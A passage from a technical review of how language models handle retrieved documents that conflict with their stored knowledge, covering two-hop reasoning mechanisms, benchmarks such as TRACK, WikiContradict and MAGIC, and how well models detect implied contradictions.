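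Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, told models that A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then asked for A's grandchild. The base versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could do this. When the researchers added a second, unrelated family, the models guessed between the two grandchildren. Nothing in the prompt contradicted what the models had learned in training. Retrieved documents contain many unrelated facts, so this weakness could cause failures that researchers attribute to conflict.

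### Agreeing and contradicting passages

Few studies have asked a model the same multi-step questions both with text that agrees with what it already knows and with text that contradicts it. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024) did so with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, so the scores are dated. The prompt included four worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning. Each test had 100 questions.

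The first test used school science questions with eight possible answers. In one, the model had to pick the aquatic animal after reading that all cnidarians are aquatic and that cnidarians include jellyfish. To create a conflict, Zhang replaced the right answer in the text with one of the wrong options. Accuracy fell from 97% to 75%, and in 20% of cases the model gave the original answer. In all of those cases, it had written down the true fact, which was no longer in the text, and reasoned from it correctly.

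The conflict explains nearly all of the loss here. The 75% and the 20% add up to 95%, close to the 97% that the model scored with true text, and the reasoning chains were sound. Missing knowledge can't be the cause, because the text supplied both facts. The new answer was also in the passage, so the model could have passed by copying it. But the model probably knew many of these science facts already, so some of the 97% may have come from memory. Every baseline whose text agrees with what the model already knows has this weakness.

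Zhang's second test is closer to the case of the invented player. It introduces characters who exist only in the text, such as a sheep called Gertrude, and states what each kind of animal fears. Half the questions are answerable. To contradict common knowledge, Zhang swapped the animals, so that "mice are afraid of cats" became "cats are afraid of mice". Going by the published totals, the model answered all 50 of the answerable questions with ordinary facts and 48 with swapped ones.

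A contradicted fact may do little harm if the model has no stored answer to the question itself. The model has learned what sheep fear but has no stored facts about Gertrude. This would fit the direct-recall shortcut that Liu and colleagues proposed for KNOT.

The swap leaves the pairs of animals intact, so a model that only connects "wolf" with "sheep" will get the right answer whichever of them is afraid. This model's answers to the unanswerable questions suggest that it did this. When told that Emily is a wolf and that sheep are afraid of wolves, it answered that Emily is afraid of sheep. It got at most 11 of the 50 unanswerable questions right in any condition.

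For newer models, the best comparison uses questions that mostly don't require combining two facts. In *Task Matters* (2025), a later and larger version of *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, Sun, Bai and Dredze first established what each model believed. They then gave it a passage that agreed with that belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. In another version, the plausible passage also explained why its claim was right. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions from the passage alone, writing an explanation before each answer.

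| Accuracy when answering from the passage | Agrees | Contradicts plausibly | Contradicts, with explanation | Contradicts absurdly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 47.2% | 55.1% |

GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, scored about 31 points lower on the absurd passages than on the agreeing ones. Sentence extraction scores barely fell, as in the earlier version.

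The clearest evidence is in the Qwen2.5-14B row, where adding an explanation to the passage recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, even though the question and answer stay the same. If the model had been unable to work out the answer, an argument for the claim shouldn't have helped so much. Repeating the passage helped about as much, so the quality of the argument may not matter. This suggests that conflict can lower accuracy without a second hop, as long as the task requires more than copying.

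Two features of the test probably make the loss look larger. The stored answer is always one of the four options, which makes it easier for the model to choose than in a free-form question. And when the passage agrees with the stored answer, the model can again score from memory. The Mistral figures are also unreliable. In a separate check on how firmly to word the instructions, Sun and colleagues report that Mistral, under neutral wording, scored 44.8% with agreeing passages and 57.5% with plausible contradictions. This is the reverse of the order in the main test, although they describe the pattern as unchanged.

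These experiments and KNOT disagree less than they seem to. Zhang's science questions supply both facts, so the extra step lowers accuracy only slightly, and most of the remaining errors come from the conflict. KNOT's spelled-out questions require the model to recall a fact from memory, and the extra step appears to lower accuracy more there.

### How a model chains two facts without writing them down

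If the extra step causes much of the trouble, it helps to know how a model carries it out. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied latent reasoning in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers). At each layer, a model has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Using a technique called Patchscopes, the researchers copied hidden states into a different prompt that led the model to put the content of those states into words.

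Take a prompt that asks for the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country. When Llama-3 answered such questions correctly, the process typically ran as follows:

1. At the end of the words that pick out the country, early layers formed the bridge entity, France. On average it first showed up at layer 6.
2. The network moved the bridge entity to the last token of the prompt, where it showed up at around layer 13, along with the relation "currency".
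3. Later layers combined the two, and the answer emerged at around layer 19.

To test whether the bridge entity mattered, Yao and colleagues replaced it at the last token, for example changing France to China. If the account is right, the model should then answer "renminbi". These replacements produced the predicted answer in 85% of cases for Llama-3 and 97% for Qwen2.5. Replacing the relation worked only 55% to 56% of the time, so that part of the account is less well supported.

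Yao and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. For some of these, the model never used the second fact successfully in any two-step question about the same bridge entity. In Llama-3, the bridge entity then reached the last token in only 18% of cases, and at layer 21 on average, by which point a successful run would already have had its answer. This is known as "hopping too late". For the other questions, the model had used the same second fact successfully elsewhere. The bridge entity then reached the last token in 60% of cases, at around layer 10, but the answer followed in only 23%. Yao and colleagues think the signal was too weak.

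The repairs support this division. Copying the bridge entity directly to the last token tended to work best when the entity had not reached that position. If it had, but the model still failed to produce the correct answer, strengthening the entity by copying a later hidden state into an earlier layer tended to work better.

Yu and colleagues explain the lateness slightly differently. In Llama-2-7B, layers 20 to 31 hold most of the knowledge that links an entity and a relation to an answer. In failed cases, the model picked up the bridge entity at about layer 28, leaving only the last few layers to look up the second fact. Those layers raised the right answer's score, but they raised the bridge entity's score more, which explains why "Maria" is such a common mistake.

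### Where the document's fact would have to enter

On this account, a document can help only if the model uses its fact early enough. When Llama-3 processes "Messi's club" in a question, its early layers start to retrieve "Barcelona" from memory. To change the answer, the model has to replace "Barcelona" with "Inter Miami" from the document before its later layers look up the league. Otherwise, it may already be producing "La Liga".

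Attention lets the network retrieve information from elsewhere in the prompt. Guo and colleagues worked out how it does this in a three-layer network trained on chains of symbols, where the prompt contains both facts: A leads to B, and B leads to C. The first layer copies into each symbol the one it follows from, so B carries the information that it comes from A. When the question is about A, the second layer looks for the symbol that carries A and finds B. The third layer then searches with B and finds C. For about the first 400 training steps, the network chose among the chains at random. After about 800, it switched rather suddenly to this method.

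When a retrieved document supplies a new first fact, the model would need half of each mechanism, using attention to get the bridge entity from the text and then looking up the second fact in its weights. Guo and colleagues' network had no stored facts to look up, and the models in Yao and colleagues' study had no document, so neither experiment tests the two steps together.

A document may make the second step easier. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) traces one failure in small networks to the fact that a network can learn to output "B" after the first fact, and to continue from "B" when it appears in the input, without learning that the two are the same thing. Adding training examples that map B to B restored two-step reasoning. When a document contains "Inter Miami", the bridge entity is already in the input, so a model might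 do better with the invented player than with two stored facts. This is a guess, but the control described above would test it.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that models work through a chain of facts in order. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama-3-8B to record the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain became readable. For four-step questions that Llama-3 answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question at layer 5.6. They call this *layer-order inversion*. The answer couldn't appear first if the model had to find each bridge entity before moving on.

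The researchers propose that shallow layers bring up many entities associated with the words of the question, including possible answers, and that deeper attention layers then select among them. An early candidate can therefore bias the final choice. When the researchers disturbed the shallow layers near the end of the prompt, GPT-J's correct answers suffered more than Llama-3's, especially on longer chains. GPT-J, the weaker model, thus seems to have relied more on these early candidates.

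This leaves the two-step account mostly intact, because two-step questions showed no inversion. In Llama-3, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The researchers suggest that this order is only the most likely path through a less rigid process. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

If they are right, though, the conflict can cause errors in a second way. The words "Messi" and "league" could bring up "La Liga" before the network has identified Messi's club. A model might then represent Inter Miami in the right place at the right time and still choose the stored answer, because that answer was already favored regardless of the club. Hidden-path questions would be especially prone to this, since "In which country is Niaqornat?" contains no cue for the London borough. That fits the larger share of stored answers on those questions, but KNOT's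 models could also write out some reasoning, so the link remains speculative.

### A second fact that has never been a second step

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) points to a cause of failure unrelated to conflict or timing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on two groups of invented facts, but built the two-step training questions from only one group. The network could therefore learn a fact perfectly without ever having used it in a two-step question.

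Accuracy depended on which fact was unpractised. The network eventually learned to answer new questions in which only the first fact was unpractised, but when the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on.

In their explanation, the lower layers already find the answer when the question needs only a single fact, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and have to use it to look up the answer, which training on single facts never taught them to do. Consistent with this, a simple linear formula predicted what the upper layers did almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts in the form of hidden states, without any two-step questions, the network improved substantially on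 the combinations it had failed. Running the input through the same layers twice also worked.

If this result carries over to retrieval, it is fairly encouraging for news about famous clubs. The transfer changes the first fact, and training text must contain many sentences that go from some player through Inter Miami to its league. For an obscure bridge entity, the model may know the second fact but be unable to use it, with or without a conflict. Testing each fact separately, as careful studies do, wouldn't reveal this. This is another reason to give the invented player the same club as Messi, since an unpractised second fact would then lower both scores equally. But all the facts in this experiment were in the network's weights, so it doesn't show that a first fact read from a document behaves like an unpractised one.

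No published study appears to trace a contradicting fact from a document through both steps. Yamin and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier research on multi-step questions had dealt mainly with stored facts. With existing tools, a researcher could put the transfer in the prompt, ask which league Messi's club plays in, and use Patchscopes to read the hidden state at the words "Messi's club". If every layer yielded Barcelona, the new fact would never have entered the chain, and the conflict would be the likely cause, provided the invented player's club did appear in the same test. If Inter Miami appeared only in the last few layers and the model answered "Inter Miami", the second step would have started too late. The most interesting outcome would be if Inter Miami appeared early enough but the model answered "La Liga", because it would then have taken in the new club and still answered from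 memory.

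## Do the failures persist with true updates and written-out reasoning?

Most of the experiments so far gave models false statements, which it is reasonable for a model to reject. A true update should be easier to accept. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to chain the facts inside the network.

Feng and colleagues test both conditions together with a benchmark called TRACK. It has 1,500 problems, 500 of each kind:

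- *Wikidata questions* chain two to six facts that were current in September 2025. One example is "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" A model whose training text ends before July 2024 may still have stored Rishi Sunak as prime minister.
- *Code problems* require functions from outside libraries. In pandas, a library for handling tables of data, `concat` has replaced the older `append`, so a model with outdated knowledge may write a program that fails.
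- *Maths problems* come with worked solutions, which a language model split into steps. Each step counts as a fact.

The researchers first ask the model about each needed fact separately and collect the ones it gets wrong. Then they give it the whole problem twice, once without help and once with the missing facts in the prompt. That second prompt also includes an instruction to update any knowledge that conflicts with the facts, and a worked example of such an update.

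They report three scores. *Answer accuracy* is the share of problems with a correct final answer. *Faithfulness* is the share in which the written reasoning entails every needed fact, including those the model already knew. The *combined score* requires both. For a problem with $n$ needed facts, it is

$$\text{combined} = [\text{answer correct}] \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} [\text{reasoning entails fact } i]$$

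where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. One omitted fact therefore brings the score for the whole problem to zero.

### What changed when models got the facts

The table shows the combined score without and with the missing facts.

| | Wikidata | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% → 13.1% | 18.7% → 18.1% | 34.8% → 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% → 83.6% | 17.4% → 18.3% | 48.3% → 49.2% |
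| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7% → 80.5% | 24.7% → 28.2% | 63.0% → 62.3% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% → 77.7% | 27.2% → 27.8% | 68.8% → 70.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% → 70.8% | 35.9% → 36.8% | 79.3% → 86.4% |

The margins of error reach about four points either way, so outside the Wikidata column only GPT-4.1-mini's gain in maths stands out.

On the Wikidata questions, the three Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini gave the right final answer more than 90% of the time once they had the facts. That is far above any result in KNOT, where the best-known models of 2022 and 2023 got about 60% of the spelled-out questions right. The Wikidata result is hard to reconcile with the view that models generally rely on memory for a fact's consequences.

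The conditions were favourable, though, because the questions name every step of the chain and every supplied fact is relevant. When a model lacks the last fact in the chain, the prompt even contains the answer. A model that lacks more facts is also given more of the chain, which may be why the smallest Qwen model has a higher combined score than GPT-4.1-mini. The Qwen model lacked at least one fact for 498 of the 500 questions, compared with 363 for GPT-4.1-mini.

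Llama-3.2 11B is an exception. Its answer accuracy on Wikidata questions rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%, and the two smaller Llama models hardly improved either. No interpretation of the evidence predicts this, because even a model that can't reason should be able to copy an answer from the prompt, and much older Llama models copied very well. The model seems more likely to have ignored the list of facts than to have used it unsuccessfully.

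The small gains in code and maths have a duller explanation for GPT-4.1-mini, which lacked a fact in only 119 code problems and 221 maths problems. On all the others, the two versions of the test were identical. On those 221 maths problems alone, its combined score rose from 69.3% to 86.4%. Spread over all 500, a gain of 17.1 points comes to

$$17.1 \times \frac{221}{500} \approx 7.6$$

which is close to the 7 points in the table.

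This doesn't account for Qwen-3 4B, which lacked a fact in 452 code problems and gained only about 4 points on them. The problems already specify which functions or procedures to use, so the extra sentence may add little. Programming is also hard for reasons unrelated to memory. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, used every required function properly in 77.0% of code problems, but its combined score was 40.6%, so nearly half of the programs that used the functions properly were still wrong. On Wikidata questions, by contrast, a chain that contained all the right facts almost always led to the right answer.

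### A wrong answer need not be an old belief

Feng and colleagues call the missing facts conflicting knowledge, but their test doesn't establish a conflict. It counts a fact as unknown whenever the correct answer isn't the most frequent of the model's ten answers. The instructions tell the model to make an educated guess and always name something, so the test doesn't separate outdated beliefs from guesses. A model that answers "Rishi Sunak" ten times has an outdated belief, while one that names ten different people as a minor official's spouse probably has no belief at all.

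The benchmark uses 34 Wikidata relations, and outdated beliefs are unlikely for many of them. Some relations, such as head of state, chief executive and football coach, change over time, but a book's author and the city where someone died stay the same. Some of the maths "facts" are intermediate results, such as the value of $p$ after subtracting one equation from another. A model that gets one of these wrong has made a calculation error, and the correct result doesn't contradict anything it learned.

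A third possibility is that the model has stored the right fact but can't retrieve it when asked for an immediate answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models can recall between 10% and 20% of facts only when they think first. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored. In TRACK, models must answer with just the name of an entity, so some of their supposed knowledge gaps may disappear once they start to reason.

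The high Wikidata scores therefore show that models can use supplied facts in a chain, but they are weaker evidence of whether models can override old facts. The ten answers per question would be enough to test this. If one wrong answer dominates, the model probably has a conflicting belief, and the researchers could report those cases separately.

### Right answers from the wrong prime minister

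A model can reach the right answer through an outdated bridge entity. If it is asked for the British prime minister's country of citizenship and uses Rishi Sunak instead of Keir Starmer, it still arrives at the United Kingdom. Feng and colleagues suggest that this happens often, which is one reason they also score the reasoning.

GPT-4.1-mini's results show how common such answers could be. Of the 363 Wikidata questions for which it lacked a needed fact, it answered 35.4% correctly with no help, but only 7.3% both correctly and with faithful reasoning. Some of the other correct answers may be lucky guesses or come from facts it recalled once it began to reason.

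With the missing facts in the prompt, accuracy on the same questions was 95.3%. The earlier formula for questions whose old and new answers coincide gives a rough idea of how often the model really used the facts. With 35.4% as the share that would come out right anyway,

$$0.354 + (1 - 0.354)\,p = 0.953$$

and $p$, the probability that the model uses the new facts, is about 0.93. So coincidences inflate the score without the facts much more than the score with them.

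### Trouble with the faithfulness score

When a model's reasoning omits needed facts, Feng and colleagues call the first omission a direct failure and any later ones error propagation. Averaged over the models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, depending on the kind of problem, and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%. The researchers conclude that single mistakes derail whole chains of reasoning. That is plausible for Wikidata questions, since a model that starts with the wrong prime minister will look up the wrong spouse. But the labels depend only on the order of the omissions. If a model omits two unrelated functions in one program, the second omission counts as error propagation even though the first didn't cause it.

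The score also penalises omissions that may be harmless. GPT-5-mini judges whether the reasoning entails, contradicts or is neutral towards each fact, and only entailment counts. A model that skips an obvious step therefore fails in the same way as one that relies on an outdated fact. When two models checked the benchmark, they judged only 88.0% of the facts necessary to solve the problem. Sun and colleagues also warn that a language model's own stored knowledge may bias its verdicts when it grades other models.

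The strangest results come from Qwen models that think before they answer. On maths problems, thinking raised Qwen-3 1.7B's answer accuracy from 57.6% to 75.6% but lowered its faithfulness from 66.8% to 19.3%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the model did better at maths by ignoring the facts. This can be checked by calculating, from the published scores, how often answers were right when the reasoning passed the faithfulness test and when it failed.

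| Maths problems with facts supplied | Right when reasoning passed | Right when reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, no thinking | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, thinking | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 4B, no thinking | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen-3 4B, thinking | 83% | 91% |

Without thinking, answers with faithful reasoning are much more likely to be right, as one would expect, but with thinking the relation reverses. This is probably because the judge wasn't assessing the reasoning that produced the answers. A thinking model typically works through the problem in a separate block of text and then gives a short reply, so a judge that was given only the reply would find few of the facts there. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether the judge was given the thinking, so this is a guess. It would also have to account for o4-mini, which scored 87.3% for faithfulness in maths even though OpenAI keeps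 its thinking hidden. That model may repeat its steps in the reply.

Scoring does not explain every loss from thinking. On Wikidata questions, which use true updates, thinking cut Qwen-3 1.7B's answer accuracy from 90.9% to 51.2% and Qwen-3 4B's from 94.1% to 63.4%. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have cut off some answers, but thinking made the same two models more accurate in maths, where it might be expected to use at least as many tokens. Thinking made little difference to the larger models' Wikidata answers. Qwen-3 8B scored 91.6% without it and 93.7% with it, and GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini were practically level.

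### Facts from 500 questions

A search program rarely returns only what the question requires. To imitate this, Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts from 10, 100 or all 500 questions and put the whole list in the prompt. Each question had four short facts on average, so the longest list could have up to 2,000 entries and about 25,000 tokens. The table gives the combined score on Wikidata questions.

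| Facts pooled from... | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.6% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, thinking | 73.6% | 45.6% | 24.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The two OpenAI models found what they needed among hundreds of irrelevant facts. The Qwen models had serious trouble finding the relevant fact, even though the wording of each question still pointed to it. For small models only, this gives some support to the view that models fail because they can't tell which facts matter. TRACK's facts are all meant to be true together, so the failures can't come from edits that spoil one another's answers, as happens in MQuAKE.

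With MeLLo, which looks up one fact at a time, Qwen-3 4B's score instead rose from 7.9% to 26.6% as the store grew. That was still less than half of the 58.8% it scored with all the pooled facts in its prompt.

Other work offers two explanations for the decline. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) finds that when the context contradicts memory, models rely on memory steadily more often as the context gets longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds that models think less when the input is long. On a set of maths problems, a long input cut Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 53%, from about 8,000 tokens to 3,800, while its responses without thinking shrank by only 19%. This might be why the thinking version of Qwen-3 8B declined most. TRACK reports neither the length of the thinking nor how many of the wrong answers were outdated, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also gives only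 the combined score for the pooled lists, so some of the thinking model's decline may again come from the way faithfulness was judged.

### Does longer reasoning favour the text or memory?

Writing out its steps could help a model use the new fact, because it can state the fact and then work from it. But longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to recall the old fact and reason its way back to it.

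When the document states the answer, written-out reasoning seems to change little. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Both models received false passages for 100 real search questions, and both gave the false answer 78% of the time. R1 often identified the problem in its reasoning. For example, one passage placed the Arctic Circle's crossing of Norway at Oslo. R1's reasoning included the fact that Oslo is far to the south and named a more likely area, but R1 still answered "Oslo" on the grounds that the question was based on the passage. Its responses to false passages were only about 10% longer than its responses to true ones.

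Without a document, longer reasoning can entrench a mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year and invented supporting details. Longer reasoning could also entrench an outdated belief, but the model in this experiment had no text that might have corrected its mistake.

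Whether the reasoning comes before or after the new evidence seems to matter more than its length. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, took two-hop questions with their supporting passages and made a second version of each passage that gave a different answer. In one case they changed the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. They had a model reason from one version, then swapped in the other and asked for the final answer. The model's context then contained both its earlier conclusion and text that contradicted that conclusion.

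For Qwen3-14B on 638 pairs of passages, the outcome depended heavily on how they asked:

- When the model continued from its earlier reasoning, it followed the current passage 14.1% of the time.
- With an added instruction to check the reasoning against the passage, it did so 12.9% of the time.
- In a new request that presented the old reasoning first and the passage last, the figure was 60.1%.
- When the model could reason afresh, with the old reasoning labelled as notes that might be wrong, it was 86.6%.

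Much of the difference between the first and third methods came from the order of the material. Putting the passage before the old reasoning in the new request lowered the third method's figure by 31.3 points. The model tends to repeat whatever conclusion it read last, and telling it to be careful didn't change that. This agrees with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models followed a false sentence less often if they had already committed to an answer.

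These results are encouraging for systems that retrieve before they reason, but worrying for systems that search partway through a task and keep their earlier notes. They are weaker evidence about stored facts, because the passage conflicted with a conclusion the model had just reached. The models did stick to the old reasoning more often when it stated the original, unedited answer, which suggests that memory reinforced it. The edit also replaced the answer itself, so a model that followed the new passage could have copied the answer from it. Even the 86.6% figure therefore does not measure how well renewed reasoning carries a fact through to consequences that the text leaves out.

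The best evidence on this is still TRACK's Wikidata questions, where over 90% of answers were right, and the causal questions from Yamin and colleagues, on which even GPT-5 did little better than chance. TRACK supplies true facts whose consequences anyone can look up. Yamin and colleagues supply false facts whose consequences are partly a matter of opinion, which is a good reason not to use their result to predict how models will handle retrieved documents.

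### Real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real passages to correct a model's wrong answers, rather than the usual false passages that contradict its correct ones. They asked questions from six datasets without any text, selected those where the accompanying document contradicted a wrong answer, and asked them again with the document.

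Three open models from 2023 kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers report that the substitution test of Longpre and colleagues had produced rates of up to 20% on one of these datasets and 75% on another, though with older models. On average, about a fifth of the answers changed from one wrong answer to another, which suggests poor reading more than reliance on memorized answers.

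Models may accept true documents because they were unsure of their original answers, rather than because the documents are true. Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that the models got wrong, and many of those answers were probably guesses. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, when it was cholera, and it is unlikely to have been confident in that answer. A fair comparison would match true and false documents by how confident the model was in its original answer.

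Real updates may also override a model's stored knowledge more easily because they tend to concern facts that change over time. Jeripity Venkata distinguishes how often a fact appears in the training text from how consistently the text records it, and uses the number of edits to a Wikidata entry as a sign of inconsistency. A footballer's club changes every few years, so a model may have stored several clubs for one player. But nearly all of the training text places Paris in France, so an experiment that moves Paris to Italy contradicts an unusually firm association.

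Invented conflicts are too easy in one respect, though, because real documents can contain the model's old answer. Kortukov and colleagues found that when a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One model first said that Beyoncé headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, and it kept that answer because the passage named her as a guest of the headliners, Coldplay. Across the datasets, models were about 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when the document contained it. Adding the old answer to the prompt under the heading "Unrelated text" raised Llama2-7B's rate of keeping it from 0.4% to 12.0% on one dataset.

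News of a change usually mentions the old fact as well as the new one. A report on Messi's move to Miami will probably name the club he left, and that name can lead a model to revert to its stored answer. The substitution test removes every mention of the old answer from the passage.

Invented text can also lower scores when remembered answers don't interfere. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious names, dates and numbers but the same structure, and put the same reasoning questions to nine recent models. All nine did worse on the fictitious versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, but they rarely gave the answer from the original article. One small model lost 6.0 points even on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. Unfamiliar material seems to be harder to reason about, or familiar material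 easier, whether or not the model remembers an old answer. A study that compares true passages with invented ones could mistake this for an effect of conflict between the passage and the model's memory.

The largest difference may be in what search programs return. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them found by ordinary web search. Human annotators judged that about half of the evidence took no clear position on the claim or wasn't enough to settle it. Evidence that supported a claim contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's own verdict 58% of the time, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a widely used set of invented conflicts.

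The researchers also measured how far evidence moved a model's probabilities for "true", "false" and "none" in the right direction, as a share of the largest possible move. For example, refuting evidence that raises the probability of "false" from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half of the largest possible move. By this measure, invented evidence supporting a claim moved the two models tested more than real evidence did. Invented evidence against a claim often moved their probabilities in the wrong direction, which real evidence rarely did. The invented tests therefore exaggerated both how readily the models follow a text and how often they move against it.

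The experiment used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that gave one-word verdicts, so it doesn't test propagation. But it does show a gap in the substitution test, whose passages always contain a clear answer. The web evidence was longer, more hedged and less likely to repeat the names in the claim, so a model more often had to work out what the text implied.

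## Do models notice a contradiction that is only implied?

To notice that a text contradicts a fact it has learned, a model has to work out what the text implies and recall the fact. The best-developed tests cover only the first part, because they put two contradictory documents in the prompt, where the model can read both claims without recalling either.

Failing such a test is a better guide than passing it to how a model handles contradictions with stored facts. Suppose one document gives the number of people aboard a ship and the number who died, and another gives a number of survivors that doesn't fit. A model that misses the contradiction with both documents in front of it would probably also miss it if the number of survivors were only in its memory. Spotting it is weaker evidence, because the prompt contains both claims and may also ask the model to look for a conflict, whereas a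 model has to recall a stored fact unprompted.

A good answer reports both values when two equally trustworthy documents disagree, but uses the new fact when a newer document implies that a stored one is out of date. Scores for detecting a contradiction are therefore more relevant here than scores for answering questions about it.

### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors flagged

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from the warning tags that Wikipedia's editors attach to inconsistent articles. They checked 261 tags, judged 130 valid, and turned those into 253 questions, each with two short passages that support different answers. They labelled 161 of the contradictions explicit and 92 implicit, meaning that a reader has to do some reasoning to see the clash. One implicit case concerns the *Lusitania*, the ship just described. One passage gives the number of survivors,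 while the other says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which implies a different number of survivors, 764.

Their guide for annotators uses a case from biology, in which one passage contains the word "monotypic" and the other the phrase "species to species". If the first passage describes a genus, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A monotypic genus contains exactly one species.
2. Something can differ from species to species only if there are at least two.
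3. The same genus can't have exactly one species and at least two.

Neither passage gives a number, so a reader can't find the contradiction by comparing the words and needs the background fact in the first step. The guide gets this fact slightly wrong. It defines a monotypic species as one without subspecies, but that definition doesn't imply a contradiction, because a species without subspecies can have any number of close relatives. Implied contradictions are evidently hard to label as well as to detect.

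Hou and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. In the main test, they told each model to answer from both passages and to reflect any contradictory information in its answer. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both values without preferring one. Llama-3-70B was correct on 55.9% of the explicit conflicts and 28.3% of the implicit ones, while GPT-4 was correct on 19.3% and 7.6%. Llama-3-70B also graded the answers, but its grades matched human grades fairly well on a smaller sample. Most of the other answers gave only one value, or gave both and favoured one.

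A model can notice a contradiction and still score low on that test because it picked one side. So Hou and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the passages contained conflicting information, using 30 explicit cases and 17 or 18 implicit ones. They then edited the passages by hand to make them agree, and asked again. The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

| | Explicit: found the conflict | Explicit: accepted the repaired text | Implicit: found the conflict | Implicit: accepted the repaired text |
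|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 50.0% | 76.5% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.3% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 89.7% | 6.9% | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 70.0% | 29.4% | 64.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.7% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |

GPT-4 scored 76.5% on the implicit conflicts, but it accepted only about a third of the repaired passages and made up a conflict in most of the rest. A model that answered "yes" to a share $q$ of the questions without reading the passages would score $q$ on the real conflicts and $1-q$ on the repaired ones, so its two scores would add up to 100%. GPT-4's scores add up to 147% for explicit conflicts but only 112% for implicit ones, and Llama-3-70B's add up to 143% and 88%. Answers graded "partially correct" count towards neither score, so a sum slightly below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a model did worse than guessing. Still, there is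 little evidence that any of these models could tell a contradictory pair from a consistent one in the implicit cases.

The sample is tiny, and only one person graded each response in this part of the study. But the result shows why a detection rate means little without a matching test on consistent text.

### Chains built from a database

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built 1,080 pairs of passages in which they could control the number of steps. They took small groups of connected facts from Wikidata5M, the database behind KNOT, and had a language model change them to contradict the original at one to four points. Another model then turned both versions into prose.

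In a conflict over a single fact, the second passage might name a different captain for the same rugby tour. In a *multi-hop conflict*, the contradiction follows from a chain of facts. For example, one original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. The altered version says that Tocantins borders another state, Mato Grosso, and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The contradiction is only implied, because the reader has to infer that a municipality can't belong to both states.

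The table covers pairs with one conflict. A model got credit only if it detected the conflict in all three attempts. The last column gives the share of multi-hop cases in which the model also identified the right sentences.

| | Single-hop, detected | Multi-hop, detected | Multi-hop, located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 59.5% | 31.8% |
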